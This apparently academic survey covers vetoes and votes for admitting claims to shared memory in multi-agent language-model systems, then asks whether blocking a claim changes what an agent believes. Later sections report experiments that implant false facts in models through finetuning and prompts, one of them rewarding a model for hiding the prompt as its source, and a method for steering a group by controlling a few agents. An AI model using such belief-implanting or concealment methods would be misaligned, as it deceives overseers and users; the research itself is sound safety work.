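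Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared a k-of-n veto with a majority vote in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen language models judged model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and human experts labelled part of the feedback as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2 percent of the invalid items. A veto that rejected an item once four judges objected caught 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid ones.

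The judges did not err independently, and they tended to catch the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones. If each had independently caught 25 percent of invalid items, seven or more would have objected to about 4 percent of them, compared with the majority's 19.2 percent. Four or more would have objected to about 48 percent, compared with the veto's 30.9 percent.

Most of the four-vote vetoes were also wrong. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so in 1,000 items the veto would catch 23 of about 75 invalid ones and reject about 42 of the 925 valid ones. These errors did little harm to Jain and colleagues' estimates of how often each model gives valid feedback, because opposite errors partly cancel in a total. In a shared record, however, each lost claim matters separately. The researchers also used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so a designer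 with a different task would need labels for that task.

### A benchmark for shared memory

The accuracy tests of StateFuse and LatticeMind mainly scored final answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on MemTX, measured admission itself in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. In the live half of their Correlated Promotion Benchmark, six agents work together for six rounds. In each round, they read their assigned documents, look up the team's shared beliefs and propose one-sentence claims, citing their sources. The admission policy then admits each claim, asks for more evidence, keeps it private or abstains. Finally, a reader running on the same model answers a question from the shared memory alone.

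All the live scenarios are invented. In one, two web pages name different people as the new head of a county board, and an official register later confirms one of them. Because Li and colleagues wrote the scenarios, they know which claims are true and which sources copy others, but they can't tell from the results how often these failures happen in deployed systems.

They ran 100 configurations, meaning scenarios or variants of them, on each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. They tested eight policies:

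- Share-all admits every claim.
- Private-only admits none.
- Majority vote admits a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
- The independence vote requires two supporting sources, counting near-identical texts as one.
- DEPEN, a method from database research, discounts sources that seem to copy from others.
- GovMem's rule, from a separate proposal for governing agent memory, sends claims with correlated support to review.
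- The source-type gate admits a claim if it has recent support from an authoritative type of source and no contradiction.
- The model judge asks a language model to choose the action.

Several of these policies resemble a veto. The source-type gate and, despite its name, the live majority vote both block a claim over a single unresolved contradiction, however much support it has. GovMem's rule also overrides the number of supporters, but it does so because they copied one another, which doesn't make the claim false. None of these policies stores a lasting objection, so an agent can propose a blocked claim again in the next round. They also never remove a claim after admitting it. Across the live runs, policies admitted 1,695 false beliefs and corrected none, although the memory software allowed corrections.

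Unanimity, which lets any agent block a claim, is the closest match to a single veto. Li and colleagues tested it only in the static half of the benchmark, which has 400 test cases with fixed verdicts from the agents, so the benchmark provides no evidence on how unanimity works when agents read and repeat one another's claims.

The table gives the percentage of false claims admitted, followed by the percentage of true claims admitted:

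| Policy | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 / 96 | 65 / 46 | 11 / 10 | 67 / 53 |
| Model judge | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 32 / 32 | 47 / 44 |
| Independence vote | 31 / 13 | 26 / 12 | 12 / 5 | 25 / 11 |
| Source-type gate | 16 / 48 | 15 / 46 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 35 |

DEPEN and GovMem's rule made the same decisions as the independence vote on the first three models. They differed slightly from it on Claude, where GovMem's rule admitted 33 percent of false claims and 11 percent of true ones.

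Only the source-type gate admitted a clearly larger share of true claims than of false ones, but not with Llama. The independence vote admitted a larger share of false claims than of true ones with every model, partly because of the mix of scenarios. It admitted nothing in the 60 basic configurations. Its admissions came from configurations with two sources, of which 20 contained a reworded copy of a false claim and only 10 contained an independent restatement of a true one.

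The percentages also count repeated proposals separately, which can make a policy look more effective than it is. When every claim was admitted, Llama's agents proposed about seven false claims per configuration, many of them restatements, while the other models' agents proposed fewer than one. With Llama, the majority vote rejected 89 percent of false claims. But one admitted copy is enough to mislead a reader, and reads made while a false belief was available fell by only 2 percent compared with share-all.

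The reader's answers are therefore more informative. These ranges cover the four models, and the last column counts only scenarios that contain a true answer:

| Policy | Reader gave the false answer | Reader gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share-all | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence vote | 11–18% | 17% |
| GovMem's rule | 11–18% | 13–17% |
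| Source-type gate | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The gate greatly reduced false answers and lost relatively few true ones, even though it rejected more than half of the true proposals, because one admitted copy was again enough for readers to answer correctly. But readers gave the true answer 90 percent of the time in two types of scenario and never in a third, where the gate admitted nothing.

When the memory held one false belief and no competing true belief, readers repeated the false one in 97 to 99 percent of 553 tests. A high rate is unsurprising, because the reader's instructions described the memory as containing vetted beliefs and told it to use nothing else. When the memory also held a true belief, the reader gave only the false answer in 15 percent of 160 tests and named both answers in another 46. All these tests came from one type of scenario, but they suggest that an over-strict rule that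 rejects a true belief may also remove the reader's only reason to doubt a false one.

Li and colleagues also tested two published components. Mem0, a memory layer already in use, merged many duplicates but left about as many false beliefs in memory as share-all did. A-MemGuard, a defence against corrupted memories, checks whether a claim is consistent with its sources and with existing beliefs. With Claude, it rejected about a third of the true claims. It rejected no false claims, because each one came with a source that supported it.

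Repetition by the agents added few false beliefs under share-all. When Li and colleagues stopped Claude's agents from reading the shared memory, the agents proposed 2.2 claims per configuration instead of 8.3, but the number of false beliefs admitted over 60 configurations fell only from 28 to 27. The false claims had come from the documents. Repeating them could matter more under a policy that counts supporters, which this test did not cover.

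### Paraphrases and false authority

To find out what the policies actually respond to, Li and colleagues gave one agent a claim from two sources. The second source was an exact copy of the first, a reworded copy or an independent restatement from an official register. The table shows how often three policies admitted the claim:

| Second source | Claim | Independence vote | Source-type gate | Perfect copy detection |
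|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | False | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact copy | True | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | False | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | True | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent restatement | False | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Independent restatement | True | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The independence vote identifies copies by similar text, so rewording defeats it. The source-type gate checks the source's label, and it admitted no reworded copy labelled as web text. But when Li and colleagues labelled the reworded copy of a false claim as a register document, without giving the source any other authority, readers gave the false answer in 70 percent of cases.

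For the last column, Li and colleagues gave the policy exact information about which sources were copies, which no real policy would have. It still admitted 95 percent of false claims that had independent support. Each figure rests on only ten configurations per model, and some come from two of the models, so small differences mean little. Under these policies, admission still clearly depended on where a claim's support came from and hardly at all on whether the claim was true.

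The policy detected paraphrases better when it treated two texts as copies if each entailed the other. It then admitted only 10 percent of the false reworded claims, but also only 15 percent of the true ones.

None of the policies had anything like a checksum, which tests the backup itself instead of counting or classifying reports about it. A veto meant to separate true claims from false ones should probably depend on a test of that kind.

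### Guarantees for juries that may abstain

Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for voting. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can abstain.

Each agent i has a fixed reliability pᵢ, its probability of judging a random claim correctly, but does not know what it is. It practises on T − 1 claims and learns after each one whether it was right. On the last claim, it votes only if it is confident enough that pᵢ is above one half. If vᵢ is the probability that agent i votes, let

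- M = the sum of (2pᵢ − 1)vᵢ over all agents
- D = the sum of (T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4 over all agents

M is the expected lead of the correct side. If M is positive, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−M²/2D). The same method shows that the group accepts a false claim with probability at most exp(−M²/2D). Karge also proves that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as agents join, provided that their average reliability stays above one half by a fixed margin and competent agents' probability of voting stays above a fixed positive minimum.

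In Karge's simulations, half of the agents are right 75 percent of the time and half only 35 percent, with 19 practice claims. If agents abstain whenever they think they are probably unreliable, most of the weaker half don't vote. For 50 agents, a normal approximation puts the majority's accuracy at about 99 percent under this rule, compared with about 73 percent if everyone votes. With abstention, however, the formula guarantees only 17 percent accuracy for 50 agents, and it takes about 1,000 agents to guarantee 98 percent. The formula proves that abstention can work, but its guarantee is too loose to certify a small team.

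The theorem also assumes that an agent is equally reliable on true and false claims. The five agents in the opening example are right about 95 percent of true claims but only 40 percent of false ones, which is why their majority admits most false claims. Jain and colleagues' judges had the same weakness. Practice might not reveal it, because if nine in ten practice claims are true, each agent will be right about 90 percent of the time and will vote with confidence. Agents with veto power therefore need separate track records for true and false claims.

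Karge assumes throughout that agents judge independently, and leaves correlated sources and tests on language models to future work.

### Finding the truth by ruling out worlds

In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge*, Gierasimczuk and Skafte prove a result for a rule much closer to a veto. Several agents start with the same possible worlds, ranked by plausibility, and each receives its own series of observations. Each agent discards every world that contradicts one of its observations. The merge keeps only the worlds that all the agents still allow, so one agent can remove a world for everybody. The group believes the most plausible remaining world.

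They show that this group eventually settles on the actual world whenever a single agent receiving all the observations would. No agent has to see everything, but every observation must be true, and the group as a whole must eventually receive every observation that is true in the actual world. The initial ranking must also suit the task, because otherwise even a single agent with all the data might never reach the truth.

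In the backup case, suppose the worlds are "sound" and "corrupt". The backup is corrupt, but all three agents initially find "sound" more plausible. Two agents see only a log that fits both worlds. The third sees a failed checksum, which fits only "corrupt", so it discards "sound". The merge then leaves only "corrupt".

A majority can stay wrong forever on the same evidence. In Gierasimczuk and Skafte's example, which has the same structure, agents rerank worlds instead of discarding them. The merge adopts the ranking that most agents share, so the two agents that learned nothing new outvote the one that did.

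Their result for ruling out worlds corresponds to a = 0 in the opening arithmetic. If no agent ever objects to a true claim, letting a single veto reject a claim loses no true ones, and further independent checks can only catch more false ones. One false observation breaks this guarantee, because the merge cannot restore a world that an agent has wrongly discarded.

Reranking tolerates errors better because a later observation can reverse an earlier one. A single agent that reranks worlds can reach the truth if it receives corrections for all its errors. In a group, one agent may make the error while another receives the correction, and Gierasimczuk and Skafte show that their proposed merge can then choose the wrong world. Giving one agent's view priority fixes their example, but giving the other agent priority produces the wrong world again. They also conjecture that their merge works with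 reranking when every observation is true.

### When a veto beats a vote

The choice depends on how often agents propose false claims and how much each kind of error costs. Let q be the share of proposed claims that are false, and let R be the cost of admitting a false claim divided by the cost of losing a true one. In the five-agent example, replacing a majority rule with a single veto keeps out about 60 more of every 100 false claims and loses about 23 more of every 100 true ones. The veto therefore has the lower expected cost if

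R > 0.37 × (1 − q)/q.

For a single veto to be worthwhile, admitting a false claim must be at least 3.3 times as harmful as losing a true one if one proposed claim in ten is false, and about 37 times as harmful if one in a hundred is. But the designer can also require two objections to block a claim. With one false claim in ten, this is the best of the three rules when R, the ratio of the two harms, is between about 0.6 and 7. A single veto is best only when R is above 7.

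False alarms have a large effect on this comparison. With d still at 0.4 and one claim in ten false, the break-even points between a single veto and a majority are:

| How often each agent objects to a true claim | A single veto beats a majority if R is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 |
| 5% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 9.1 |

When shared sources produce a correlation of 0.5 between agents, their false alarms overlap, which lowers the break-even point from 3.3 to 2.3. The veto still compares well with a majority vote, but it gives much less protection because it catches only 66 percent of false claims instead of 92 percent.

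A vote is usually better when each agent can recognise most false claims alone. If d rises to 0.9 and a stays at 0.05, a majority vote of five independent agents admits less than 1 percent of false claims and loses almost no true ones. Letting any one agent veto a claim would catch the few remaining false claims but still lose 23 percent of the true ones.

In the backup case, R is very large because wrongly deleting last week's copy could destroy the only good backup. A checksum computed on the right file also rarely gives a false alarm, and it provides evidence the log does not contain. All three points favour giving the checksum agent a veto.

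## Does blocking a claim in shared memory change what an agent believes?

A veto directly changes only the shared record. Suppose the checksum agent vetoes claim b, "the 3 March backup completed", and every copy of the record excludes it. Log reader A may still have b in its view, act on b, or run on a model that represents b as true.

The system has the most control over A's view, because it can leave excluded claims out of whatever it retrieves for A from the record. But a language model works from its whole context, meaning all the text it receives as input, and the record supplies only part of that. The claim can persist or return by four routes:

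- Private memory. A may have saved "3 March backup: done" in its own notes before the veto. Merging the shared record doesn't change those notes, and A may reload them the next day.
- Earlier context. If A read the claim an hour ago, the sentence is still in its conversation.
- Training. The model may have learned the claim from its training data. This can't happen with last night's backup, but it can with a general claim such as "this backup tool verifies every file it writes", which may have been true of an older version.
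- Fresh inference. A may work the claim out again from claims that nobody has vetoed.

A designer can close the first two routes by filtering A's notes and giving A a fresh context after each veto, but A then loses useful context too. Leaving the old text in place and adding a correction is easier, but the correction then comes after the claim it corrects. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on contradictory evidence within one context and found that they were consistently biased towards whatever came earlier. An explicit notice that the claim has been withdrawn might work better than a passage that merely disagrees with it.

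A can also act on b without stating it. If someone asks A for a clean-up script, A may write one that deletes last week's copy, and a filter that searches A's messages for b would find nothing.

### When supplied text contradicts training

Researchers usually test what a model learned in training by asking it a question without any supporting text. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, defines the model's trained knowledge as the answer it gives in this test. The researchers then add text that contradicts the answer, ask again, and record whether the model gives its trained answer, the text's answer or something else. This measures the model's output, but a model that gives the text's answer may have accepted it or may only be doing what the prompt seems to require.

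Whether a model follows a passage or keeps its trained answer depends heavily on the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier experiments. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept their trained answer 47 percent of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that argued for a wrong answer, models followed the passage 96 percent of the time. When Chen and colleagues (2022) gave models 50 to 100 passages, the models fell back on their trained answer in less than 3.6 percent of cases. *Three Regimes* attributes these differences to the quality and amount of the text, although models also changed a great deal between 2021 and 2024.

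Newer models still have this problem. *Task Matters* (2025) varied whether a task called for the supplied text, for trained knowledge or for neither. GPT-5.2 sometimes used its training when the task called for the text. On those tasks, it scored about 31 points lower when the text implausibly contradicted its training than when there was no conflict, the largest drop of any model tested. It also often used text that it should have ignored. According to *Three Regimes*, its accuracy on tasks that called for trained knowledge fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when a plausible but contradictory passage was present.

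If the system silently removes "this backup tool verifies every file it writes" from A's view, nothing in the view contradicts A's training. A is then like a model that gets the question with no text, the condition that brings out the trained answer. The system should therefore probably show the veto and its reason when a model may have learned the claim in training. If A has seen the claim only in the record, hiding it is safer, because a notice that quotes the claim puts it back in view.

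A notice's wording will also affect how well it works. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites research showing that models' agreement with a text varies with how much certainty the text expresses and how prominent its subject was in the training data.

Changing a model's internals instead of the text it is given looks unreliable so far. Some researchers have identified attention heads, small components of a model, that seem to make it rely on either the context or its trained knowledge. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which these heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly. Adjusting one head may therefore not steer the model reliably, and the effect of adjusting several is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

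### How deeply a model can take on a false fact

Experiments that try to make models believe something false give a better idea of what it would take to change an agent's beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, ranging from the plausible (a golfer turned down a move to a rival league) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They compared three methods:

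- Prompting: they wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.
- Editing: they used AlphaEdit, a program that overwrites particular associations in the model's weights.
- Document finetuning: they trained the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resembled those for true statements. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven. The challenges included a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions.

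| Method | Used the fact in related tasks | Kept the fact when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often not |
| Editing | Usually not | Usually not |
| Document finetuning | Usually | Usually, except for absurd facts |

A veto notice is a form of prompting, so it will probably change an agent's behavior in routine work more easily than what it reverts to under pressure. The finetuning results are even less encouraging, because a model that has learned something false from many documents may keep defending it after another agent explains the mistake. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B and six implanted facts, letting the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens (word fragments) had almost no effect on how often it gave the false answer.

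The activations are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on ordinary true and false statements. It classified most of the false facts as true after both finetuning and prompting, even though the prompted models often abandoned those facts in debate. A positive result from this kind of probe is therefore poor evidence of a lasting belief. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of the false facts. It failed only on the most plausible ones implanted by finetuning.

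These experiments also suggest that overwritten knowledge can come back. Editing often changed one aspect of a fact but left related knowledge unchanged, so the old answer could return when the model was asked about the subject in a different way. Even after finetuning, the model that used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the original knowledge was evidently still available.

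Unlearning aims to remove knowledge without replacing it, so it needs a different test. Slocum and colleagues note that unlearning evaluations test whether an adversary can extract the knowledge again, whereas theirs test how deep and general a new belief is. A designer who wanted to enforce a veto by unlearning would have to run extraction tests on the vetoed claim b, because a model that no longer states b unprompted may still be able to produce it.

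### A model that treats its prompt as knowledge

A merge rule would have much more influence if models treated what the record supplied as their own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to build such a model by training Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts. They placed each document's fact before it, in a marked field of the prompt. They then put new false facts in the field and counted how often the model acted on a fact without naming the prompt as its source.

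On simple questions, the original model did this 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The original rate is low partly because the measure excludes answers that cite the prompt. In a smaller test, the original model went along with the supplied fact in 30 percent of answers, but only 8 percent did so without citing the prompt. The 30 percent matters more for a veto, because deleting a backup does the same damage whether or not the agent cites the prompt.

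Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the facts as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they make more likely. When the prompt contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared strongly in the original model, but in the trained model they appeared no more than for true facts.

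This is the best evidence so far that text in a prompt can alter more than a model's answers, but it has several limits. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The trained model backed down when challenged more often than models finetuned on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded one version for not mentioning the prompt, and they warn that this may have taught it to hide the source without believing the fact any more deeply.

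The method adds beliefs, and the experiments did not test whether removing a fact from the field also removes every trace of it from an ongoing conversation. Letting a model like this read a shared record would also be risky, because it would adopt any false claim that the admission policy admitted. Sutradhar and Roger see the method as a research tool, not something to deploy.

### Whether this is belief

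Philosophers disagree about what it would take for a language model to believe anything. Daniel Dennett, whose work Slocum and colleagues cite, held that a system has a belief if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does. Sutradhar and Roger use a similar standard, on which a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as if it does. By this standard, a model believes a fact if it relies on it across many tasks and defends it when challenged. Others hold that a belief is an internal state that represents the world and guides reasoning, and can object that a model might produce the same behaviour by playing a role. A model's activations offer some evidence on this but don't settle it. The stricter probe in *Believe It or Not*, for instance, responded partly to how "normal" a statement was, which isn't the same as whether the model takes it to be true. Paul Churchland, whom Slocum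 and colleagues also cite, doubted that even human minds contain beliefs in the everyday sense. It seems most sensible to treat belief in a model as a matter of degree and to report each test separately, since the inverse-cube model passed some and failed others. On any of these views, an agent that consistently acts as if b were true endangers last week's backup.

### Agents that accept only permitted claims

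Logicians have described agents whose beliefs would respond to a veto by design. Most of this work starts from the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*). *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) lists the theory's eight basic postulates. One of them, success, requires an agent to believe a claim after revising its beliefs by that claim.

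An agent that obeys the success postulate can't reject new information. Falappa and Simari, in *Some approaches to Belief Bases Merge*, object that we sometimes have better reason to trust what we already believe than what we have just heard. They name credibility-limited revision and screened revision among the theories that drop the requirement.

In credibility-limited revision, the agent has a set C of claims it is willing to accept. If K is the agent's current set of beliefs and K * x is the result of an ordinary revision by claim x, the new rule ∘ is

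- K ∘ x = K * x, if x is in C
- K ∘ x = K, otherwise.

If C leaves out b, no report of b can make the agent believe it. But the rule only screens new inputs, so an agent that believed b before the veto keeps believing it until some other operation removes it. An agent can also infer b from an input that is in C. Suppose A already believes "if the job wrote its end marker, the backup completed" and then hears "the job wrote its end marker", which is in C. If A's other beliefs are compatible with this report, A accepts it and now believes b, although b is not in C. To prevent this, the designer can count an input as credible only if everything the agent would believe after accepting it is credible too. The same sentence may then be credible for one agent and not for another, depending on what each already believes.

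Screened revision protects a core of existing beliefs. The agent rejects any input that contradicts the core, and when it accepts an input, it gives up other beliefs before core ones. If "b is false" belongs to A's core, A rejects reports of b. When A learns about the end marker, it has to give up the conditional instead of concluding b. This prevents A from inferring b, but it requires more than a minimal veto, since A must actively believe that the backup did not complete.

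### Merging first, then revising

Both of these theories describe one agent receiving one claim. Gauwin, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Conciliation through Iterated Belief Merging*, study a group that repeatedly merges its members' beliefs and feeds the result back to them. In each round, the group computes a merged set of beliefs M under an integrity constraint μ. Each agent then combines M with its own beliefs K in one of two ways:

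- A credulous agent revises its own beliefs by the group's, so its new beliefs are K * M.
- A sceptical agent revises the group's beliefs by its own, so its new beliefs are M * K.

Suppose the veto on b is a constraint, with μ = "b is false". Every merge in this family must satisfy its constraint, so the merged beliefs M imply μ. By success, K * M implies M, so every credulous agent believes that b is false after one round, whatever it believed before, and still does in later rounds. A sceptical agent instead adopts M * K, which implies K by success, so if it started out believing b, it never gives it up.

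The two groups use the same merge and constraint and differ only in the order in which each agent combines M with K. So whether a veto changes an agent's beliefs depends on a rule inside the agent, which the merge can't impose.

The sceptical process always stops, because each round can only remove worlds from those an agent considers possible. The number of rounds is at most the total number of worlds the agents consider possible at the start, minus the number of agents. In one of Gauwin and colleagues' examples, three agents start with three, three and four worlds, so the limit is seven rounds, and their beliefs stop changing after two. But sceptical agents reach a consensus only if their beliefs were compatible with one another and with μ at the start.

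Gauwin and colleagues prove that the process stops for credulous agents under some merges, including those that treat any two different worlds as equally far apart. They conjecture that it also always stops under merges that count the basic claims on which worlds differ. They tested every case with up to three agents and three basic claims, and each settled in fewer than five rounds. Credulous agents may settle without agreeing. In an example with four agents and no constraint, two settle on one world and two on another. A constraint would still bind such agents, since they obey it after the first round whether or not they agree on anything else.

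### Beliefs that spread through a network

Agents often influence one another without any central merge. A belief flow network represents this as a directed graph, where a link from one agent to another means the first can influence the second. At each step, one link becomes active and the receiving agent revises its beliefs using the sender's. Schwind, Inoue and colleagues (2024) prove in *BeliefFlow* that all agents eventually reach a consensus if influence can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries.

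The agents may use different revision rules and may be slow to change their minds, but each must accept any consistent input after hearing it a fixed number of times, keep its beliefs consistent, and treat logically equivalent inputs alike. Every link must also have some minimum chance of becoming active at each step.

The theorem guarantees agreement but not truth. Schwind, Bourgne and Inoue (2026), in *Characterizing Consensuses in Belief Flow Networks*, work out which beliefs a group can end up with. If the initial beliefs are compatible, the only possible consensus is their combination. If they conflict, a belief φ can become the consensus when two conditions hold:

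1. Each agent's initial beliefs either follow from φ or contradict it.
2. At least one agent that rejects φ holds beliefs that cannot all be true together with those of the φ supporters who can influence it, directly or through other supporters.

In one example, an engineer believes that a prototype is safe and performs well, an auditor believes that both claims are false, and a project manager believes that the client will continue. If the engineer and the auditor communicate only through the manager, every possible consensus combines the manager's belief with either the engineer's view or the auditor's. If everyone can influence everyone else, the group may also conclude that the client will not continue, which nobody believed at the start.

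In the backup case, suppose the log readers believe b, the checksum agent believes b is false, and all three can influence one another. Both conditions hold for b and for its denial, so either can become the consensus. If the agents accept every input immediately, the checksum agent may hear from a log reader before it has sent its own report. It would then adopt b, and no agent in the network would still believe b is false.

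The outcome changes if the checksum agent can influence the log readers but nobody can influence it. Its view eventually reaches both log readers, and all three agents then believe that b is false. In the model, agents keep any belief they all share, so the group never returns to believing b. Adding more log readers doesn't change this. This is the closest the theory comes to a veto on beliefs themselves, but a mistaken checksum would spread just as surely.

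The 2024 paper also studies bribery, in which an outsider controls a few agents' beliefs to steer the whole group. Schwind and colleagues show how to find a strategy that controls the fewest agents in polynomial time, using only the shape of the network. The method could help a designer decide where to place trusted checkers or help an attacker choose targets. In AIhub's *How can we characterize consensus in a network of agents?* (2026), one of the researchers cautions that these are guarantees about the formal model, not direct predictions about real groups.

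### Do language models revise their beliefs this way?

Language models don't reliably meet the assumptions of any of these theories. Credibility-limited and screened agents apply a fixed test to each input. A program can apply such a test before text reaches a model, but once a sentence is in the context, whether the model accepts it depends on the sentence's plausibility, the amount of supporting text and the task. A model may therefore adopt the group's view on one question and keep its trained answer on the next. Because it is neither consistently credulous nor sceptical, the proof that credulous agents obey a constraint doesn't apply to it.

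Sutradhar and Roger found that models acted on false facts more often when the prompt presented them in a narrative style, although the theories require agents to respond the same way to logically equivalent inputs. The theories also require an agent's beliefs to be consistent, which is hard to reconcile with a model that applies an inverse cube law in one conversation and calls it false in another.

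Belief flow networks require that some fixed number of repetitions always persuades an agent. Repetition may well help, since models rarely kept their trained answer when given 50 or more passages to read. But Slocum and colleagues' finetuned models usually kept to their false facts through four turns of debate, and no experiment has established a number of repetitions that works for every claim. Many revision rules also favour the latest input, whereas the models Yang and colleagues tested favoured the earliest.

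A designer could keep an agent's official beliefs in a separate program that follows the credulous rule, and use the language model only to translate between those beliefs and ordinary sentences. The theorems would then apply to the program but not to the model, which could still describe the 3 March backup using an old log in its context while the program listed b as false.

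## What can be proved or tested about enforcement?

A designer can prove some parts of a veto's enforcement and only test others. Five things must hold between the checksum agent's objection and a log reader's next action, and they need different kinds of evidence:

| What must hold | Best available evidence | What the evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the record converge | Machine-checked proof | The network and the agents behave as the proof assumes |
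| No vetoed key enters the admitted set | Machine-checked proof | Every program that reads the record applies the same formula |
| Restatements get the right key | Tests on samples, or a proof if agents fill in a fixed form | Later sentences resemble the sample, or agents fill in the form correctly |
| The agent's view omits the vetoed claim | Proof for text taken from the record, tests for everything else in the context | The designer knows every source of text |
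| The agent's output doesn't depend on the vetoed claim | Paired experiment | The experiment measures the behaviour that matters |

### Proofs that a computer has checked

The convergence proof for the pair (C, V) takes only a few lines, but convincing arguments about replicated data have often been wrong. *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in Distributed Systems* (Gomes, Kleppmann and colleagues, 2017) lists five shared-editing algorithms whose inventors claimed a property that copies need to converge without a central server. Other researchers later found counterexamples to all five. Two had machine-checked proofs, which failed because they rested on false assumptions.

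A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. It can't check whether the axioms describe a real network, so Gomes and colleagues included a model of the network in their proof, which they wrote in the proof assistant Isabelle. The model allows any number of machines. Messages can arrive late, out of order or never, and machines can stop permanently. Two of the model's six axioms are that every message has a unique identifier and that each machine processes a message only after the messages its sender had already seen.

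Their main theorem concerns two machines that have applied the same operations, each exactly once. The machines may use different orders, but each operation must come after any that its author had seen when issuing it. Two operations are concurrent if neither author had seen the other's. If swapping concurrent operations never changes the result, the theorem guarantees that both machines are in the same state. The proof is harder than it looks because an operation may succeed in one state and fail in another, as when a machine tries to delete an item it doesn't have.

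Gomes and colleagues applied the theorem to three data types, including the observed-remove set, which can store vetoes that agents may withdraw. One of the researchers, who had never used a proof assistant before the project, specified that set and proved it correct in about four hours.

That proof covers the version in which agents send individual operations. For sets that agents merge as whole copies, like C and V, Gomes and colleagues credit an earlier Isabelle proof by Zeller and colleagues (2014). *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in δ-CRDTs* (2020) reuses the network model from Gomes and colleagues to prove that a counter merged this way converges. It also defines a set that only grows, which the simplest veto is built from.

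The axioms help identify attacks the proof doesn't cover. A dishonest agent that gives two vetoes the same label breaks the axiom about identifiers, so the theorem no longer applies. The proof for the observed-remove set also requires each removal to list exactly the labels its author has seen. If a dishonest agent withdraws a veto it hasn't received, a machine that receives the withdrawal first finds nothing to remove and later adds the veto, while a machine that receives the veto first ends up without it.

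Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the shared result is correct, since a merge that always returned an empty record would converge too. The second requirement in the table therefore needs its own proof. For the simplest veto, the proof takes one line, because B = C \ V contains no element of V.

The formula is easy to verify, but other software may bypass it. A search index might read C directly, or a program might use a copy of B that it saved before the veto arrived. Isabelle can translate definitions into runnable code, and Gomes and colleagues used this to run their counter on a simple network, but a designer still has to test the surrounding software. Gomes and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found critical bugs in several formally verified distributed systems, often because the proof had assumed something that the network, libraries or operating system did not provide.

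### Checking every state

A model checker explores every state that a finite model of a system can reach and checks whether any of them breaks a rule. Suppose three agents exchange two messages, the claim b and a veto on it. Each agent has received neither message, only the claim, only the veto, or both, so there are at most 4³ = 64 combinations. The model checker can confirm that no copy containing the veto ever admits b. If the designer had used last-writer-wins instead, it would find the run in which a log reader repeats its report and undoes the veto.

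The number of states grows quickly with the number of agents and messages. With five agents and ten messages, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion. Model checkers can often treat similar states as one, but checking a system with three agents doesn't prove anything about a system with four.

Some model checkers also work out what agents know. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation that would look the same to that agent as the current one. Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, apply such a checker to consensus protocols, which agents could use to seal a round of claims and vetoes. They tested whether agents decide as soon as they know enough, and found several published protocols in which agents could safely decide earlier. The checker could also generate the faster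 versions, though only for small groups. The models assume synchronised rounds and include agents that crash or fail to send messages, but not agents that lie.

The CALM theorem implies that if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, an agent must coordinate with others to confirm that a claim has not been vetoed.

Parameterised model checking covers groups of any size. *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, applies it to robots that repeatedly adopt the majority opinion among a few random neighbours. Instead of tracking each robot, the model tracks the share of robots in each state, rounded to a finite set of values. If a property holds in this model, it holds in every swarm much larger than a neighbourhood, and if it fails, some real swarm violates it.

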